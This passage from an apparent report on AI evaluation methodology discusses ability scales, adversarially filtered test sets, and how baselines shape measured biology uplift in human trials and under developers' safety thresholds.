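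The abilities and difficulties have no natural zero, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves every prediction unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to 0. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year.

A single score can't describe everything a model can do. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Echo's test also suggested differences between models in vulnerability research, which a single score would hide.

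The method is also unreliable for identifying sudden jumps. In simulations where progress did not speed up, it indicated an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a later version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index gives every other model a range of plausible values, so a reader can see when two models are too close to rank. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on the index, 145.4, but different slopes. Going from an expected score of 20% to one of 80% takes about 35 points of ability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful across a wider range.

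Two sets of test data can also overlap too little for their scores to be compared directly. According to an outside summary titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has its own version of the index, based mostly on internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones for this reason.

### Why items that nobody solves say little

Suppose two models have abilities of 0 and 1. On an item with a difficulty of 0.5, their chances of success are 38% and 62%, so a few dozen such items would usually show which is better. On an item with a difficulty of 6, their chances are 0.2% and 0.7%, so both would almost certainly fail. Very easy items also rarely show which model is better, because both almost always pass.

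When items have the same slope, the information an item gives about a model's ability is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of success, so it is highest at 50%. Testers would need about 25 items with a 1% chance of success to learn as much as they would from one item with a 50% chance.

The difficulty of these items is also hard to estimate. An item that every model fails could be slightly too hard for the best of them or impossible. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had done well on them. Epoch AI's index includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

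Removing solved targets takes out the most informative ones first. After several sweeps, most of the remaining targets are ones the old model nearly always misses, so rerunning it reveals little about its ability. Similarly, the four scores of zero on FrontierMath Erdős can't show how much harder the list gets when the solved problems are removed.

### Keeping only what a model gets wrong

Some test designers choose hard items on purpose by *adversarial filtering*, which means keeping only the items that a chosen model gets wrong. CASP's 2026 call for targets had an informal version of this rule. A protein that AlphaFold3 predicts well probably wasn't a CASP-grade challenge, but "If it struggles, we want it." A newer method that beats AlphaFold3 on such targets may have improved less than the scores suggest, because AlphaFold3's failures helped to select them. (CASP targets were already harder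 on average than a newly solved structure picked at random.)

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effects of filtering with 18 language models. They started with four existing tests of language understanding and common sense. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of the questions and removed the questions that most of the classifiers answered correctly. They then gave all 18 models the remaining questions.

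Filtering made the tests harder. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The filtered scores were so close together that small differences changed the ranking, and the order depended on which model was used as the filter.

The model used for filtering usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The researchers tested a version trained separately from the one that filtered the questions, so the drop wasn't just regression to the mean, in which a low recorded score partly recovers on a retest. The two versions evidently shared some weaknesses. Fresh reruns therefore remove the effect of bad luck, but they can't make the filtered set a fair sample of everything the old model can do.

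People can also write questions specifically to defeat a model, as they did with RoBERTa-Large in the second and third rounds of ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Most models scored about as well as chance on those rounds, though the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance because the writers had kept the questions it got wrong, so its score doesn't mean that it understood less than a model that guesses.

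Filtering also raises the share of bad questions. Phang and colleagues had labels from five people for each question in two of the tests, and those people disagreed more often on the questions that survived filtering. Some of these questions may have been ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. If 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer key, and a model answers 90% of the other 980 correctly but always fails the 20, then 17% of the 118 questions it gets wrong are faulty. If a better model then solves 60% of the 98 sound questions but none of the faulty ones, the faulty share rises to 34%. False alarms could build up in the same way among the remaining suspected vulnerabilities if testers don't confirm each one.

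The models in this study had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers trained them separately for each test, so the effects may differ in size for current systems. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models, which should spread the penalty across those models but wouldn't resolve disputed answers. They also advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the model that filtered it.

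### The minimum for a residual-difficulty baseline

A *residual-difficulty baseline* is the score the old model would get on the residual set if it had another fair chance. Estimating it requires at least reruns of the old model, a difficulty measure fixed beforehand, and a set of shared items.

Testers should match the old model's reruns to the new model's runs and report the result of every run. If they combine several reruns and count anything found at least once, the old model gets more attempts than a new model that runs once.

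Testers should choose the difficulty measure before they see the new model's results. CASP's assessors had 16 formulas to choose from, and a developer with as many options could pick the one that makes its new model look best. The measure should also predict which targets the old model found in its first sweep, because otherwise it can't correct for the loss of the easy targets.

The shared items connect the residual set to the original pool. For software, they could be known flaws in a frozen snapshot whose fixes came out after both models' training cutoffs. For FrontierMath Erdős, they could be the easier conjectures in OEIS Open, if the models solve some but not all of them. Testers need many shared items. In the example above, the new model leads by one unit of ability. With 30 shared items, the 95% interval for that lead would be about −0.1 to 2.1, so the models could be equally good.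 With 100, it would be about 0.4 to 1.6.

If testers can't rerun the old model, they can sometimes still put an upper limit on its expected score on the residual set, the targets it missed. As long as its chance of finding each target stays the same, those targets are at least as hard for it, on average, as the original pool. Model A found 54% of that pool, so its expected score on the residual set is at most 54%. Model B found 58% of the residual set, so it beats A there even without an adjustment. For this comparison, testers need to know the total number of targets, as they would with a list of open problems or a snapshot with planted flaws.

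## Biology evaluations and trials of human uplift

A biology question can be reused after an AI model has answered it, unlike a software flaw that developers have repaired. But an earlier model can distort the measurement of a later one. Once models do very well on a set of questions, the set can show little further improvement. Many biology evaluations also measure what people can do with a model's help, and the comparison group may already be using an older model.

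Developers run these evaluations mainly because they worry that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. They look for *uplift*, which is how much better people perform with a model than a stated comparison group does. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

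### Why uplift depends on the comparison group

A model's measured uplift depends on what it is compared with, even when its own success rate stays the same. Suppose that 10% of novices complete a task with internet search, 25% with an old AI model and 35% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 25 percentage points over search but only 10 over the old model. If 4% succeed with only a textbook, its uplift over that group is 31 points.

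In human trials, the 10 points correspond to marginal capability, while the 25 points are closer to full-pool capability because earlier models' successes don't reduce them.

Small gains can add up to a large one. Suppose a developer treats a gain of 10 points over the previous model as significant, and five releases in a row each add 6 points. The success rate rises from 10%, the same as with search alone, to 40%, but no single release reaches the threshold. If the developer compared each release with search instead, the second would pass the threshold with a gain of 12 points.

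The comparison group can also change unintentionally. If half the search group secretly used the old model, the group's success rate would be 17.5% instead of 10%, and the new model's uplift over search would appear to be 17.5 points instead of 25. Search engines now show AI-written answers by default, so testers have to block these as well as the chatbots.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

The largest public trial of novices in a real laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without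 the usual safety filters. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group did so, and five (6.6%) in the internet group. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's is 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

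The AI group did better on some other measures. On a task that involved keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference could be due to chance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues added an analysis combining all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

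The trial was too small for tasks this hard. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. The result is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large uplift from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

Participants mostly kept to the tools assigned to their group. The organisers blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, and only four people in the internet group reported occasionally using AI for help. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions. But the AI group's tools changed during the trial. GPT-5 became available on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, and participants could switch freely between models. The trial therefore measured the combined uplift from the models available that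 summer and can't show how much uplift a new model adds over an old one.

### Rechecking the trial with newer models

Some people took the small effect as a sign that laboratory work depends on skills that nobody can learn from text. Others thought the models weren't good enough yet. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for the reason in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Their analysis was a joint project of RAND and SecureBio, which works on biological risks.

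They started with a part of one task that people could do entirely on a computer, choosing the right materials from a list. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested any materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them later succeeded in the laboratory, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. The remaining 29 had a plan that could have worked. If all 12 successes came from this group, its success rate was 41%, compared with 21% for the 56. The effect of hands-on skill is probably somewhere in between, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

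Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that the older models did much worse on badly written questions. A new trial with 2026 models could therefore find more uplift. Giving old and new models the same questions is a cheap matched comparison, but it tests only the advice, not how many novices would recognise better advice, follow it and get the experiment to work.

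### Novices at a computer

Trials of computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI answered a little over 17% correctly, compared with about 5% for those limited to the internet. The study describes this as 4.16 times the accuracy, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is for an odds ratio. The ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4.

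The AI group could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 was added when it came out halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it. The researchers tracked all AI use on their own platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere. Most of the people who did the written tasks were paid hourly and got no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat.

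The resources available to the comparison group make a big difference, even when they don't include AI. On a long virology problem, the internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues think AI didn't help because everyone received the key research paper, so nobody had to find it. Incomplete instructions and refusals by some models also affected this result. A few participants found questions from two of the other sets online, which is the human version of contamination. The researchers stopped using one of those sets early.

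AI alone often did better than novices with AI. On one set of molecular biology questions, AI alone scored 49% and novices using AI scored 25%. The novices evidently weren't getting all they could from the models, so a trial with people may show little difference between an old and a new model even if the new one is much better. Such a trial fairly measures what novices would gain today, but its results could soon be out of date if novices learn to use the models better or let them do more of the work.

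Novices therefore gained a lot on computer problems but little in the laboratory, using models from about the same period. Much of the difference must come from the tasks, and neither trial's results reliably predict how much novices would gain on the other kind of work.

### Planning trials and a rival model as the baseline

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent trial, which had 527 participants in four fields, 139 of them in biology. People with limited training wrote plans for an imaginary attack, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The study, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tested a model before its release.

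In the biology trial, 45 people planned with only a search engine, and 49 planned with the model from the start. Another 45 planned with a search engine on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. The researchers decided in advance to count uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, both for people who started with the model and for people who revised with it.

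The biology results did not meet this rule. Only the radiological weapons results did, and Amazon then changed the model and its filters until a repeat test no longer showed material uplift. The rule is strict, because a model that greatly helped people write new plans but not revise old ones would not meet it. Nobody in the trial spent a second day revising without AI, so some of any improvement on that day could come from the extra time. This would exaggerate the uplift, which makes the lack of a material effect in biology somewhat more convincing. The trial assessed only written plans, and nobody tested whether they would work.

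Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of the biology plans, well above the study's 10% threshold. So the model could give expert-level help without giving people a material advantage over a search engine, which an evaluation of its answers alone would not show.

These trials all compare AI with the internet, whereas a trial of *Beam*, a model from the company Reflection, used another AI model as the baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested whether Beam gives novices more help than the existing model Kimi K3 in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. This is the right comparison for the company's purpose, which was to learn the marginal risk of releasing Beam. An expert graded the plans on 14 points, and there was no laboratory work.

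The trial was small, and one person who used Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined score. If that person had been in the Beam group, Kimi K3 would have looked far weaker and Beam far stronger, even though neither model had changed. When results vary this much between people, comparing two models requires many more participants, or having each participant use both models on different tasks.

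### How biology tests wear out

Trials with people take months, so developers rely heavily on tests they can give directly to a model. These tests quickly become too easy. METR (2026) recounts that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A rule that only checks whether a model matches the experts can't distinguish o3 from a better model.

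In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic still reports the model's score on these virology questions. Mythos 5 got 56%, Mythos Preview 57%, Opus 4.7 50% and Opus 4.8 47%. All four scores are more than twice the experts' average of 22%, so the comparison with experts no longer helps to tell the models apart. The questions could still separate these models from a much better one, because the scores are far from 100%.

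Another test requires a detailed plan for a long virology problem, and Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. On one of the test's two tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, slightly below Mythos Preview's 0.81 and Opus 4.7's 0.82. Anthropic doesn't think Mythos 5 is worse at virology, and attributes the lower score to shorter answers that often left out small steps the grading scheme rewards. That explanation is plausible, but it means that differences of a few points near the threshold reflect writing style as much as ability.

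In one test, which Anthropic developed with the company Dyno Therapeutics, models study measurements of RNA sequences, predict the results for other sequences and design new ones. The original scores no longer separated the latest models well, so Anthropic added two harder measures. One is how well a model predicts the best 5% of sequences, and the other is how good its typical design is, instead of only its best. Anthropic chose these after seeing which measures separated recent models, so they may exaggerate the differences among those models. It kept the original scores for its formal comparison with people.

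Anthropic also gave each model the same eight graded reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview and asked it to improve on them. This measures what a new model can add to an old model's work. Mythos 5 did best on most of the measures. The models also got twice as many tokens and up to 24 hours instead of two, so their improvement over the original test can't all be due to the reports.

In a third test, models predict which altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble correctly. Every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 has beaten the reference program, so beating it no longer distinguishes a new model from earlier ones. But when Anthropic supplied training data that could mislead the models, the earlier ones did worse, while Mythos 5 did about as well as before. The data for both Dyno tests are unpublished, which protects them from contamination, as with the holdouts in mathematics.

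OpenAI has also turned to unpublished results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The answers come from 21 experiments that seven academics carried out in 2025 or 2026 and haven't shared publicly. With so few experiments, a model that is right 70% of the time would be hard to distinguish from one that is right 60% of the time. In EUREKA-Bench, another new test, models invent methods for prediction problems and are graded separately on accuracy and novelty. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine laboratory tasks and uses them to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

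Old scores can be wrong for other reasons too. Anthropic found that errors in its software had affected some of Opus 4.8's biology results and published revised ones with very small changes. Safeguards can also distort a comparison, because a model that refuses to answer gets a low score even if it knows the answer. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of the model rarely refused requests on one sensitive test, while comparable versions of earlier models had refused. SecureBio also tested a version without any biological safeguards. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models overall and no sudden jump.

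Anthropic also asked experts to try to get dangerous help from Mythos 5. A panel from the consultancy Deloitte judged it more capable overall than Mythos Preview. Experts can notice improvements that don't show up on a test earlier models have already worked through, but a reviewer who knows which model is newer may expect it to be better.

Anthropic's strongest evidence of a new biological capability came from an exercise in which six teams used Mythos 5 to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three teams included specialists in plant disease and three had only general biologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model made up for the missing expertise, but if the teams were equally good, generalist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team also used Mythos 5, so the exercise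 can't show whether Mythos Preview would have done the same.

### What safety thresholds compare with

Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is "currently the primary barrier" to developing new ones.

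Neither definition mentions an earlier model, so a series of small improvements can't avoid these thresholds, though it could avoid a limit on the gain from each release. But the definitions don't fully fix the baseline. "Significantly help" doesn't specify what tools people would otherwise have, and "currently" allows the second baseline to change over time. If existing AI models made the experts less scarce, a new model could do the same work without replacing what was then the primary barrier.

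Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, as it did with many earlier models. It concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, though this judgement was much less clear than before. It rates the catastrophic risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model.

A different part of the policy does use earlier models as the baseline. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it releases several slightly better models without analysing them, the baseline stays the same and the small gains add up until they trigger an analysis. If it voluntarily analyses each one, the baseline moves every time. That is harmless as long as each analysis covers the total risk and not just what has changed since the last one.

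Amazon's study defines uplift as the gain over what people could achieve with other publicly available research or tools. Taken literally, this definition would count any AI model the public can use among those tools. But the study's examples are internet search, published research and online forums, and its comparison group had only a search engine. As public models improve, uplift measured against a search engine alone will differ more and more from uplift measured against all public tools.

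### The case for each baseline

The argument for comparing a new model with existing tools is that an attacker can use those tools whether or not the developer releases the new model. In the earlier example, cancelling the release would prevent the success rate from rising from 25% to 35%, but would not bring it back to 10%. If evaluators used search alone as the baseline, they would attribute to the new model 15 percentage points that the old model had already added. They would also count a model worse than the old one, with a success rate of 20%, as adding 10 points.

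This argument is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can take them back. It is weaker for a model that people can use only through its developer's service. The developer can withdraw that model or add filters, so the 15 points it contributed needn't be permanent.

The case for a fixed baseline is that society faces the total risk, however many companies contributed to it. If each company compares its model only with its rivals' latest releases, each can truthfully report a small increase while the total keeps growing. Disease surveillance, vaccine stocks and other measures that limit the damage also have to be sized for the total risk.

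Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasters' judgement that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the Active Site trial would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That uplift is relative to using the internet. A series of trials that each compared a new model only with its predecessor could find a ratio of 1.4 every time and never show that the total uplift over the internet had reached fivefold.

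The baseline is also hard to keep constant. People recruited in 2026 have more experience with AI than people recruited in 2023, and the web pages they search include more text written by AI. Testers can block chatbots, but they can't recreate the internet or the participant pool of 2023. They therefore have to measure the search group's success rate again in each trial.

Testers can compare a new model with both existing tools and search. The gain over existing tools is the better guide to whether releasing that model increases risk, while the gain over search is more useful for deciding how strong safeguards need to be across all models.

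### A trial with three groups

One trial could measure how much the new model helps people compared with both internet search alone and the previous model. Testers would randomly assign people to internet search, search plus the previous model, or search plus the new model. All three groups would get the same unpublished tasks, time and training. Both models would run without safeguards and remain unchanged during the trial, and graders would not know which group a result came from. Testers would log all AI use and count everyone's results in their assigned group, including those of people who broke the rules.

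Comparing a new model with the previous one takes far more people than comparing it with search. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 10% and 35%, a trial needs about 40 people per group, but it needs about 330 per group if the rates are 25% and 35%. A trial with 330 people in each AI group and 40 in the search group would have 700 participants, more than four times as many as Active Site's. Scoring partial progress and having each person do several tasks would both reduce this number. The tasks would also have to be easier than Active Site's core sequence, which almost everyone failed.

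Repeating the trial with new tasks would keep the questions from wearing out, as long as the previous model takes part each time. Suppose the tasks in a second trial happen to be harder:

| | Internet search | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| Second trial | 6% | 24% | 32% |

The model that was new in the first trial is the previous model in the second. The newest model beats it by 8 points on the same tasks, but comparing the older model's 35% in the first trial with the newest model's 32% in the second would suggest that the newest model is worse. Uplift over search is also misleading across trials. It rises only from 25 points to 26, because the second trial's harder tasks cut the older model's uplift to 18. CASP's 2024 assessment avoided the same problem by including the public AlphaFold servers.

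Timing is the main practical obstacle. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report 18 days later, while Active Site's laboratory sessions took eight weeks. A big advantage of testing before release is that nobody in the other groups can secretly use the new model. A short computer-based trial might fit into the period before release, but a laboratory trial would not. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running long trials separately from the release schedule, ideally every six months, and using them to check whether the quicker tests are still reliable. According to the same article, skilled staff for these trials are harder to find than funding.
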